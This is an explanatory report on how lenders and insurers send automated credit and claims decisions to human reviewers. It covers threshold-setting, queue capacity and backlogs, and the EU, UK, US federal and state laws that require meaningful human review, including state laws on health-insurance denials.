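# Human review of automated lending and insurance decisions: setting escalation thresholds, staffing the queue and handling backlogs

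## How an automated credit or claims decision reaches a human reviewer

Many lenders and insurers let software decide routine applications and claims and send the rest to reviewers, who may be called underwriters, credit analysts or claims handlers. An automated decision is an approval, refusal or payment that software makes with no person deciding the case. An escalation threshold is the score, amount or condition at which a case goes to a reviewer instead of software. The review queue is the set of cases awaiting a reviewer's decision.

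The threshold also determines how many cases reviewers receive. Reviewer capacity is the number of cases the staff can decide properly in a day, and utilisation is the number of cases arriving for review each day divided by that capacity. If cases arrive faster than reviewers can decide them, the excess builds up from day to day as a backlog.

### A loan application

The example in this section is an invented lender that offers personal loans online. Its figures are also invented. The lender receives 1,000 applications each working day. One applicant asks for $12,000 and enters his income, rent and existing debts. The software adds his repayment history from a credit bureau, checks his identity, and computes a score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means he is more likely to repay.

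The lender has set two cut-offs. The software approves applications that score 70 or above and declines those that score below 50. Scores from 50 to 69 form the review band, and those cases go to a person. This applicant scores 61. On an average day (invented figures again), the software approves 600 applications and declines 200. Another 160 go to a reviewer because they fall in the review band, and 40 more for other reasons. Each file includes the software's recommendation. Granting the $12,000 when the software recommends refusing it would be an override by the reviewer.

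Real lenders vary in how much they leave to the software. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the German process from a roundtable and interviews with 19 experts, ten of them employees of lenders. The bank's system combines the bank's own data on the applicant with an outside credit score and shows staff a traffic light. Green means the front office should generally approve the application, and red means it should reject it. On yellow, the loan officer brings in a risk analyst, who weighs further criteria and decides largely independently of the system's recommendation. An employee therefore handles even the green and red cases at these banks, whereas the invented lender's software acts alone outside the band.

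Firms send the middle scores to people because software is most likely to be wrong when its estimate is close to the line between approval and refusal, so reviewers can correct the most mistakes there. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, analyse the same two-cut-off rule for social media posts and argue that their findings apply to other work where reviewers are scarce. Choosing cases by score works neatly only if all types of case are equally unpredictable. A score far from the line but based on thin or odd information may deserve review more than a borderline score based on good information, which is one reason firms don't rely on the score alone.

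### An insurance claim

Lemonade, a US insurer that sells renters, home, pet and car cover, describes the equivalent process in its *Form 10-K* for 2025. Suppose a customer's bicycle is stolen. She reports the theft to a claims bot in the company's app, adds a receipt or a note of where she bought it, records a video explaining what happened, and enters her bank details. The bot may pay or decline the claim within seconds. If Lemonade has not authorised the bot to settle that sort of claim, or if the bot detects a concern, it assigns the claim to a human specialist based on expertise, workload and schedule. The specialist sees the customer's insurance history, risk indicators, any alerts of suspicious activity and, where possible, the software's coverage determination.

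### What else sends a case to a person

The simplest trigger for human review is the amount of money involved. German banks commonly treat about €1 million as a risk threshold and involve more people in decisions above it, according to Züger and colleagues. The hypothetical lender sends every request above $25,000 to a reviewer, regardless of its score.

Missing documents are another reason for human review, and so is information that the form has no place for. One bank adviser told Züger and colleagues about a man close to retirement who had accepted a severance payment. The payment easily covered the ten months until his pension started, but the rating system classed him as having no income. Other staff said they handled parents on parental leave manually. These cases are difficult because the software may not detect that anything is missing. It then computes a low score and, if no person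 is involved, declines the application.

The remaining triggers are:

- a fraud flag, such as an identity document that doesn't match the bank account;
- a policy rule, by which management reserves a category of case for people (a new product, say) regardless of score;
- a legal requirement that a person take part in certain decisions;
- a request from the customer for a person to look at the case.

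### Four kinds of review

"Human review" covers four rather different jobs, and a firm may do one of them well and another hardly at all.

A yellow light means the software has no firm answer. The German risk analyst then gathers whatever is needed to decide the case.

In some reviews, the software recommends an adverse decision (a refusal, a reduction, or worse terms for the applicant or claimant), and a person must confirm it before it takes effect. Reviewers can agree in seconds but have to justify disagreeing, so they may sign off the software's output without examining the case, which is called nominal review. Züger and colleagues report the criticism that firms sometimes include a person mainly to have somebody to hold liable.

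Investigating suspected fraud takes different skills and much more time per case, since the investigator has to question the documents themselves. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises large banks in the euro area, discussed the practice with 13 banks. In the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the banks describe models that raise alerts in real time and expert investigators who follow them up. Once investigators clear an alert, the loan application or claim returns to the ordinary process for a decision.

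Appeals come after the decision, when a customer disputes the outcome, often with new evidence. The reviewer needs the authority to reverse the decision. If the refusal was automated, this may be the first time anyone reads the file. At some banks in the ECB workshops, the "human in the loop" for credit decisions only explained the decision to customers who asked, which is useful but doesn't involve deciding the case again.

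The differences between queues matter when one gets too long. A lender can shorten a queue of unclear cases by moving a cut-off, but if it shortens a queue of proposed refusals by letting the software refuse, it removes the human check on those refusals.

### How many decisions software makes alone

Some company filings give high automation figures, but their meaning depends on how they are defined. Upstart runs a US marketplace that assesses borrowers for banks, credit unions and investors. Its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026) puts the share of "fully automated" loans at 91% for the first half of 2026, down from 92% a year earlier. This is the share of loans made that needed no human involvement by Upstart between the first rate request and the funding, so it excludes refused applications. In the second quarter, only 19.7% of rate inquiries led to a loan, and the rest came from both people the software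 turned down and people who didn't like the offer. For car loans and home-equity credit lines, Upstart counts only the steps up to approval, because some jurisdictions require human steps before the money moves. It leaves its revolving credit line out of the figure.

The average also hides large differences between products. Upstart automatically approved under 1% of its home loans in June 2025, 10% in September and 20% in October, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*. Its company-wide figure for the third quarter was 91%.

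Lemonade reports that it automated roughly 55% of claims from start to finish as of the end of 2025. This figure includes both payments and refusals, and it counts claims rather than money. The share of money paid without a person is probably lower, since the claims Lemonade describes as paid almost instantly are simple theft and standard pet claims. Lemonade also reports that its bot takes 96% of customers' first reports of a loss without human help, but that figure doesn't measure decisions.

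Supervisors have published less. The banks in the ECB workshops said that their models support human credit decisions except for small retail loans, which are described as "often" automated on one slide of the summary and "sometimes" on another. The summary gives no percentage and relies on the banks' own accounts. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, warn against generalising from so small a sample. In Britain, the survey behind the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found fully autonomous decision-making in one in 50 uses of AI, as reported in The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. This is compatible with Upstart's 91% because the survey counts uses, and a single use may decide ten cases a year or a million. A new round of the survey is under way, with results due by the end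 of 2026, according to Whittaker (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*.

### Three ways to relieve the queue by lowering the standard

Lykouris and Weng's other objection to fixed cut-offs is that they don't adjust to the number of incoming cases or available reviewers. In a busy month, the same band produces a longer queue. A firm that doesn't hire more reviewers can approve more cases automatically, decline more automatically, or keep the threshold and shorten each review.

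Suppose each review at the hypothetical lender takes 30 minutes. Its 200 cases a day then need 100 hours of reviewers' time, and each of the three changes would save 20 of those hours.

| Change (all figures invented) | Cases reaching a person per day | Minutes per review | Reviewer hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 30 | 100 |
| Approve automatically from 65 instead of 70 | 160 | 30 | 80 |
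| Decline automatically below 55 instead of 50 | 160 | 30 | 80 |
| Keep both cut-offs, shorten each review | 200 | 24 | 80 |

Lowering the approval cut-off and raising the decline cut-off can reduce reviewers' workload by the same amount, but they affect applicants differently. Suppose that 40 applicants a day score from 65 to 69 and reviewers refuse 8 of them, while another 40 score from 50 to 54 and reviewers approve 12 (invented figures). Lowering the approval cut-off to 65 would then approve 8 loans a day that a reviewer would have refused. Raising the decline cut-off to 55 would turn away 12 applicants a day whom a reviewer would have accepted. Reviewers also make mistakes, so not all of these 20 outcomes are errors, but without human review the lender can't tell which are.

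Both changes are loosening, which means changing thresholds so that fewer cases reach a person, whether the software then approves or declines the released cases. Shortening reviews is not loosening, because it leaves the thresholds unchanged, and the lender can still report that a person reviews 20% of applications. But a reviewer with six fewer minutes may not make the phone call that would have revealed the severance payment, and if the cuts continue, the result is nominal review. An insurer has the same three options: raise the amount that the software may pay, let it refuse more claims unchecked, or give handlers less time for each claim.

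### Why the loosening is tempting

The costs of review appear in the current quarter's accounts. Upstart spent $52.6 million on verifying and servicing borrowers in the second quarter of 2026, about 15% of its fee revenue, up from $39.3 million a year before. Much of that is loan servicing rather than review, but the company names the automated share as a driver of its margin. It also says more automated verification helped turn more inquiries into loans, so delay loses business too. Lemonade reports that its cost per pet claim fell from $65 to $14 as it became more efficient.

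Errors take longer to appear than savings. In mid-2026, Upstart was still forecasting returns on its loans from the second quarter of 2023. It expected those loans, along with loans from the following three quarters and late 2024, to miss their target returns. Upstart does not blame automation for this in its filing, and it attributes the later recovery partly to more cautious underwriting and a steadier economy. Still, a manager who loosened an escalation threshold in spring 2023 would have seen the savings that summer and learned of some of the poor results only three years later. Others would have borne much of the loss. Investors and partner lenders took on 92% of the money lent through Upstart in the first half of 2026, and Upstart kept the other 8% on its own books.

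A review queue can shrink for a good reason: the software has improved, so fewer cases need a person. Upstart says it raised automation over the years while keeping fraud very low, and Singh and colleagues list fewer manual reviews as a benefit of better fraud detection. A shrinking queue is a problem when a lender or insurer moves the cut-offs because of the backlog, without having learned anything new about the cases it releases.

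Wrongful refusals are the hardest errors to notice. A bad loan eventually defaults, but an applicant whom the software wrongly declines never gets the loan, so the lender has no repayment record that would reveal the mistake. A firm can look for such errors through below-threshold testing, in which people review a sample of the cases that the threshold keeps from review. This testing takes reviewers' time, which is scarce when there is a backlog.

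## Which credit decisions a person must review, and by when

A lender can move a cut-off only where the law lets software decide. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, a lender can usually refuse a credit application automatically, provided that a person will review the refusal if the applicant asks. US federal law gives applicants no general right to a human reviewer, but it entitles them to an answer within 30 days and to the specific reasons for any refusal.

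### The European Union's ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If the invented lender operated in the EU, the ban would cover the 200 refusals its software issues each day. Applicants would not have to object first, because the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

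A lender can automate the decision only if automation is necessary for a contract with the applicant, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the applicant has explicitly consented. Otherwise, a person must decide each case before the decision takes effect. A lender that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

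In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that automation can be "necessary" when sheer volume makes routine human involvement impractical, but they expect a firm to consider whether a less intrusive method would do. A lender with 1,000 applications a day has a fair argument for automating the clear cases. Its argument is weaker for applicants who score from 50 to 54, because its staff have been reviewing them until now. If it automates these decisions only because the queue is long, it has to explain why automation has become necessary when hiring more reviewers would also have worked.

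A lender needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest recognised in law to base an automated decision on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. It isn't enough that a contract requires the decision. An application that lists a disability benefit as income may fall under this rule, so a lender without consent should send it to a reviewer whatever its score.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would have let firms treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the decision, which would have helped the lender with its 50-to-54 group. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban. Member states discussed the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise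 text on Omnibus VII* (2026) in February. The *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that the changes to Article 22 appear to have been dropped from the draft compromise. The existing article remains the law, and in September 2026 Thomas Helbing's legal commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, still described it as a general prohibition.

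The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive goes further than Article 22. It lets a consumer demand human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing, even if a person made the final decision. The consumer can ask for an explanation, give their own view, and request a review of the assessment and the decision. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026 through their own laws, so a lender has to check the wording and start date in each country.

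### When the credit score is itself the decision

Many lenders buy a score from a credit bureau and have their own staff issue the answer, which makes it unclear who decided. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. One customer had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined the method but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. An administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

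Article 22 applies only if three conditions all hold, and the Court took them in turn:

- **A decision.** The GDPR does not define the word. The Court read it broadly enough to include calculating the probability that a person will repay, because the preamble speaks of "measures" that significantly affect someone.
- **Solely automated processing.** Nobody disputed this. SCHUFA's software computed the score from personal data in order to predict behaviour, which the GDPR calls profiling.
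- **A legal or similarly significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice relied on that finding and concluded that the score affected applicants significantly.

When a lender "draws strongly" on a bureau's score, the bureau has therefore made an automated decision by producing it and needs one of the three exceptions. The Court was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from the bureau, and the bank generally would not have the information to give one.

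The same credit score could count as a decision if banks almost always follow it, but only as an input if they weigh it against many other factors. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what banks did with the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It did not set a percentage for how often banks must follow a score before it counts as a decision.

Züger and colleagues draw the broader rule that a decision is still automated if a person merely accepts the software's recommendation. The ruling does not go that far, since it concerned a bureau's score, not a bank's reviewers, but its reasoning gives their rule some support. If a score is decisive because banks nearly always follow it, adding a reviewer who nearly always follows it changes little. A bank whose front office rejects every application with a red light would be unwise to assume that an employee's involvement takes those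 refusals outside Article 22.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

Annex III of the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk any software that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score, except software used to detect financial fraud. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on it, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The lender must assign this job to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

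The AI Act does not require a person to decide each application. Staff who monitor the system and can step in might satisfy Article 14, so Article 22 of the GDPR remains the more important rule for individual cases. But the Act will make it harder to staff a review queue with people who lack the training or authority to disagree with the system.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but legislators split the AI Act changes from the rest of the Omnibus to extend that deadline in time, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Representatives of the member states confirmed a compromise on 13 May (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*). The amendment entered into force on 27 July and postponed the duties for credit scoring to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

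### The United Kingdom's test of meaningful involvement

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 ended the general ban on solely automated decisions. It replaced Article 22 of the British version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A lender may now refuse credit automatically without having to meet one of three exceptions, but it must tell the applicant about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Restrictions much like the EU's remain for health and other sensitive data.

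These safeguards apply if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the phrase in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. A reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can change the outcome;
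- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria in every case before the lender applies the decision. The ICO rejects spot checks as a substitute because nobody has looked at the cases outside the sample. Refusals left out of below-threshold testing therefore remain automated decisions.

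The ICO says that designing or building a system does not count as involvement in its later decisions, which weakens the argument that a lender's managers made the decision when they chose the cut-off. The ICO accepts that a system applying a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop takes, is not making a decision of its own. It treats a lettings platform differently if its software analyses a person's rental and payment history to judge whether they may rent. Credit scoring resembles the lettings case because the software evaluates the applicant before it applies the cut-off.

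Reviewing a refusal after an applicant complains is a separate duty, which the ICO calls human intervention. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the lender should give the reviewer all the data the system used. The reviewer must consider any new evidence from the applicant and be able to change the decision. Merely explaining the decision, as some banks in the ECB's workshops did, would not be enough. The ICO also advises firms to monitor the results of these reviews, because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system.

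The articles are binding, but the five criteria are the regulator's draft view. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Ministers can also define by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

Many firms may be overestimating how much human involvement their decisions have. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support" because a person takes some part. It cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. The organisations were describing their own practices, and the survey did not assess them against the ICO's criteria.

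### The United States: a deadline and reasons

US federal law regulates the answer that an applicant receives and mostly leaves open whether a person or a machine decides. Discrimination law, including the 2026 change to Regulation B, limits the grounds on which a lender may refuse, and supervisors' guidance on models covers how a bank validates its scores. Neither gives a refused applicant a general right to have a person review the decision.

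The main rule for the queue is Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender must notify the applicant of an approval, a counteroffer or a refusal within 30 calendar days of receiving a completed application. An application is complete once the lender has everything it regularly uses to assess that type of loan, including credit reports. Time spent waiting for a reviewer counts toward the 30 days.

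A refused applicant is also entitled to specific principal reasons for the decision. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The reasons must also describe the factors that counted in the decision. For the near-retiree with the severance payment, an accurate notice from the software might read "insufficient income". The refusal would still be a mistake, but he would know what to dispute. The lender could then choose whether to have anyone read his reply.

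The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, applied these requirements to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it concluded that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't state the specific reasons for a refusal. In 2023 it added that a lender may not just tick the nearest reason on the regulation's sample form if that reason is inaccurate or too vague. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check that both circulars are still in effect before citing them. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it applies with or without the circulars.

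Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets people dispute errors in a credit bureau's file. An applicant can use it to get a wrong entry corrected and then apply again, but the law does not require the lender to reconsider its refusal.

### California and Colorado

California has come closest to a European rule. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making cover, among other decisions, whether to provide or deny a loan. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using the technology for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for those decisions.

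Under the California rules, a decision has human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. This is close to the ICO's test. A business whose process fails the California test generally has to either let people opt out of the automated decision or offer an appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn it.

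California's rules will probably have little effect on ordinary consumer lending, because the state's privacy act exempts personal information that is subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal privacy law for financial firms. The exemption covers most of what a person submits when applying for a personal loan. A sole trader's application for business credit is more likely to fall within the state's rules.

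Colorado's AI law, passed in 2024, would have let people appeal an adverse lending decision, with human review where technically feasible. In 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, partly to leave time to rewrite it. A lender in Colorado should therefore check the law's current text and start date rather than rely on summaries of the 2024 version.

### What a backlog does to the deadlines

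| Duty | Clock starts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU and UK: respond to a request for human review of an automated decision | Lender receives the request | One month; up to two more in limited cases |
| US: notify the applicant of the decision | Lender receives a completed application | 30 days |
| US: refuse an incomplete application or ask for what is missing | Lender receives the application | 30 days |
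| US: notify an applicant who has not accepted a counteroffer | Lender notifies the applicant of the counteroffer | 90 days |
| US: supply the reasons, if the refusal notice only offered them | Lender receives the applicant's request | 30 days |

A growing backlog can seem harmless for months before decisions start to miss the 30-day limit. Suppose the invented lender loses staff and its reviewers can handle only 180 cases a day, while 200 complete applications a day still arrive for review. The backlog grows by 20 cases each working day. After a month, a new case waits just over two working days. After nine months, the backlog is 3,780 cases and a new case waits 21 working days, or about 30 calendar days. If reviewers take the oldest cases first, nearly every case that arrives after that will be late. Restoring capacity to 200 cases a day would stop the backlog from growing but wouldn't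 clear it, so applicants would still wait about 19 working days.

A lender has few excuses for a late decision. It can ask an applicant for missing information, but that doesn't help with a complete file that nobody has opened. Regulation B forgives some clerical and technical errors if the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent them, but a chronic shortage of reviewers is hard to describe as a clerical error. The two-month extension in Europe doesn't solve the problem either. The ICO allows it when a request is complex or when the same person has made several requests, and does not mention staff shortages.

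Regulation B requires a prompt answer but doesn't require a person to decide, so the deadline gives a US lender an incentive to send fewer cases to human review. In an invented example, letting the software decline everyone who scores from 50 to 54 would take 40 cases a day out of the queue and produce their notices on time. Reviewers would have approved 12 of those 40 applicants, but the lender would still comply with the rule on notices as long as the stated reasons were accurate.

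The same change saves less work in the EU or the UK, because refused applicants can ask for a person to review the decision. If one in ten of the 40 did so (also an invented figure), four cases a day would return to the reviewers, each with a one-month limit, and the net saving would be 36 reviews a day. That saving would depend on the other applicants not using this right, which the lender must tell them about.

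### Hurried review and its legal status

A lender that keeps its cut-offs and speeds up its reviewers avoids the 30-day problem, but the reviews may become nominal. The lender may then be making automated decisions while telling applicants that people make them. If so, in the UK it would have to give those applicants the safeguards for automated decisions. In the EU it would also need one of the three exceptions, which it may never have considered because it believed the ban did not apply.

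The Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises advice that firms should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, because the law may treat their decisions as solely automated. Reviewers also need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* reports that the ICO repeated in November 2026 that some human involvement does not necessarily take a decision outside the rules.

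Reviewers who agree with the software in most cases may still be reviewing them properly, because good software is usually right. To tell whether they are, the lender needs other evidence, such as which documents the reviewer opened, how long the case took, and why the reviewer agreed. Reviewers tend to stop keeping these records when the queue is under pressure, since writing down a reason is one of the easiest steps to skip.

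## Which insurance decisions a person must review, and by when

US lending law mostly lets the lender choose whether a person or a machine refuses an application. Health insurers have less choice in a growing number of states, where software may approve a treatment but a qualified person must make or review any refusal based on medical necessity.

Many of these laws concern prior authorization, in which a doctor asks the insurer to agree to a treatment before the patient receives it. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), for example, lets insurers use algorithms to process and approve requests, but not to deny care as medically unnecessary without human review.

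California's wording is less clear on automatic approvals. SB 1120 prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the act, *California SB 1120* (2024). The next sentence of the act allows only a licensed clinician to determine medical necessity, which on its own might rule out automatic approvals too. But that sentence refers back to a rule about denials and modifications, so software can probably still approve care. The California State Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 1120*, lists that rule under existing law, so it predates the act.

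An insurer that wrongly approves a treatment pays for it, so it has its own reason to check approvals. A wrongful denial harms the patient, who may not know enough to dispute it.

Insurers report much more interest in automating approvals than denials. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) summarises a survey of 93 insurers by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of US state insurance regulators. Among companies selling individual major medical cover, 68% were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests and 12% to deny them. These figures are self-reported and don't separate use from exploration.

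### The arguments for speed and for review

Speed is the best argument for automation, and it matters to patients as well as insurers. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), 93% of physicians reported delayed care, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department. When software approves a routine scan in seconds, the patient is spared the wait. In the Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall prior authorization bill heard in house committee* (2026), even Senator Tina Orwall, who sponsored the Washington law, described insurers as "slammed" with requests.

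Software also applies the same criteria to every file, whereas two clinicians may disagree about the same patient. This consistency helps only if the criteria suit the patient. If the software misreads an unusual medical history, it will misread every similar history in the same way.

Physicians argue that refusing care is a medical judgment. In the Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026), Orwall says only physicians should have the power to refuse care "because they've taken an oath to do no harm". In the AMA survey, 61% of physicians were concerned that insurers' use of AI is increasing denials. The survey measured concern among people with a stake in the issue, so it doesn't establish that denials rose.

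Physicians also have money at stake in downcoding, where an insurer pays a claim at a lower billing code than the doctor submitted. The AMA's *State Advocacy Update* (2026) objects to automated programs that cut payments without justification or a check of the patient's record. The patient has usually been treated before the claim is downcoded, so the doctor bears the immediate loss. But Illinois legislators found that improper downcoding may discourage doctors from treating people with complex conditions.

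The patients' case for human review before a denial rests largely on how few of them appeal. InsuranceNewsNet's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* reports that Josh Becker, the California senator who wrote SB 1120, said health insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of them. The figures cover denials for any reason, and many patients presumably had no good grounds to appeal. Still, if patients requested human review as rarely as they appeal, a right to review on request, which refused borrowers have in Europe, would leave nearly all denials unread. Mandatory review before a denial would also cover patients who don't know to ask.

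### Seven state laws compared

The laws differ in what they cover. Washington's concerns prior authorization, while California's also covers reviews during and after treatment. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) applies to prior authorization and to claims that doctors submit afterwards. The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026) limits the use of AI in prior authorization. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) covers utilization review, the US term for checking whether care is medically necessary. (It has nothing to do with the utilisation of reviewers.)

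Illinois has passed the *Transparency in Downcoding Act*. Indiana has passed HB 1271, which prohibits insurers from downcoding a claim based solely on an AI tool's output, without a health professional's review of the medical record, according to Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026) in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*.

| Law | Who must act | What that person must examine | In effect |
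|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A licensed clinician competent in the clinical issues decides | The treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances | 1 January 2025 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director reviews each denial individually | No list, but the director must use independent medical judgment | After 30 June 2026 |
| Iowa HF 2635 | A physician in the same or a similar specialty as the requesting physician decides and signs | No list for the initial decision; medical records and submitted literature on appeal | 1 July 2026 for the limit on AI; 1 January 2027 for the reviewer |
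| Washington SB 5395 | A licensed physician or other licensed health professional decides | The same three things as in California | 11 June 2026 |
| Georgia SB 444 | A person conducts a review in which a clinical peer participates | No list | 1 January 2027 |
| Indiana HB 1271 (downcoding) | A health professional reviews the claim | The patient's medical record | 1 July 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3114 (downcoding) | Any person makes or reviews the decision | The information the doctor included on the claim, under national coding guidelines | 1 January 2028 |

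In Iowa, if the person requesting the treatment isn't a physician, a clinician with relevant experience in the same or a similar specialty decides instead.

### Independent judgment or a signature

If a law requires only that a person take part, the review may be nominal, so the exact wording matters. Arizona's wording is the strictest. The medical director must "exercise independent medical judgment" and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. The act doesn't mention AI, so the same rule applies whether the recommendation comes from software or a nurse. An earlier version would have prohibited AI denials outright, according to a bill summary from the Arizona House of Representatives. *Navigating AI and Claim Handling in 2026* (Davis and Kennedy-Benjamin, 2026) states that the director must sign each denial, but the act doesn't mention a signature.

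Utah has adopted similar language, effective 1 January 2027. An Oklahoma proposal, by contrast, would require human review but not necessarily independent judgment, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*.

California and Washington specify what the clinician must review and consider, without using the word "independent". This may be easier to enforce, because an investigator can more easily find out whether the clinician opened the patient's history than whether the clinician's judgment was independent. In Washington, the denial notice to the doctor must also include the responsible clinician's credentials, board certifications and specialties. In California, it must include the clinician's name and direct telephone number, so a clinician who expects the patient's doctor to call has a reason to read the file.

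Iowa requires the reviewer to sign a statement of the specific reasons for the denial, and the insurer to attest that the reviewer has the right specialty, training and expertise. An insurer could truthfully attest to this even if the reviewer spent only seconds on the case. The right to a consultation is a better safeguard. If the doctor who requested the treatment asks for one, the insurer must arrange it within seven business days of notifying the doctor of the denial. The consultation must be with a qualified reviewer, but not necessarily the one who signed.

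Iowa's limit on AI started six months before its rule on reviewers. During those six months, the act only prohibits using AI as the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or downgrading a request on medical grounds. An insurer could argue that any human involvement, even a click, means the software wasn't the sole basis. An earlier draft of Georgia's act, the General Assembly's *S. B. 444*, used the same phrase, but legislators replaced it. Under the final act, software may not issue an adverse decision until a person has conducted a review with a clinical peer, and it may not supersede the peer's judgment.

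Georgia's act only requires that the clinical peer "participates" in the review. Someone else can conduct it, and the act doesn't define how much participation is enough. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) and Silverboard and colleagues both describe a stricter duty to obtain a licensed provider's "review and approval".

The Illinois law sets its lowest standard for the reviewer at the initial decision. A bill the Illinois General Assembly considered would have required a physician in the relevant specialty to make each downcoding decision after a documented review. The enacted version allows any person to do this, and that person may simply review the software's decision. Insurers must have a policy requiring the person to consider the information on the claim. If the doctor disputes the result, someone who has experience providing that kind of care and had no direct part in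 the original decision must examine all the pertinent medical records the insurer has received.

None of the acts in California, Arizona, Iowa, Washington, Georgia and Illinois sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. An insurer with two clinicians has the same duty as one with ten that handles the same number of denials. Regulators will have to infer from files and logs whether the reviewers had enough time to carry out that duty.

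Some states have begun to collect figures that might help. Silverboard and colleagues note that Washington insurers must report how many prior authorization requests they deny with the aid of AI. Maryland insurers must report their adverse decisions every quarter and disclose whether software was involved, and the state's insurance commissioner can investigate a significant increase. These reports would show a jump in denials, but they might not show that clinicians had started to sign without reading, because the number of denials could stay the same.

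### Decisions outside the state laws

The duties in California, Arizona and Washington apply only to denials based on medical necessity. A health insurer can also refuse a claim because the policy excludes the service or the patient's cover has lapsed. Those refusals usually depend on facts that software can check, but the software can get them wrong. An insurer with too few clinicians also has a reason to record a doubtful case as one of these refusals, because the duties don't cover them.

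State insurance law doesn't reach every health plan. The Illinois act exempts employers that pay for their staff's care themselves under the federal benefits law. Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run mostly for people over 65, follow a federal rule that took effect in January 2024. It requires a physician or other professional with appropriate expertise to review the plans' medical-necessity decisions.

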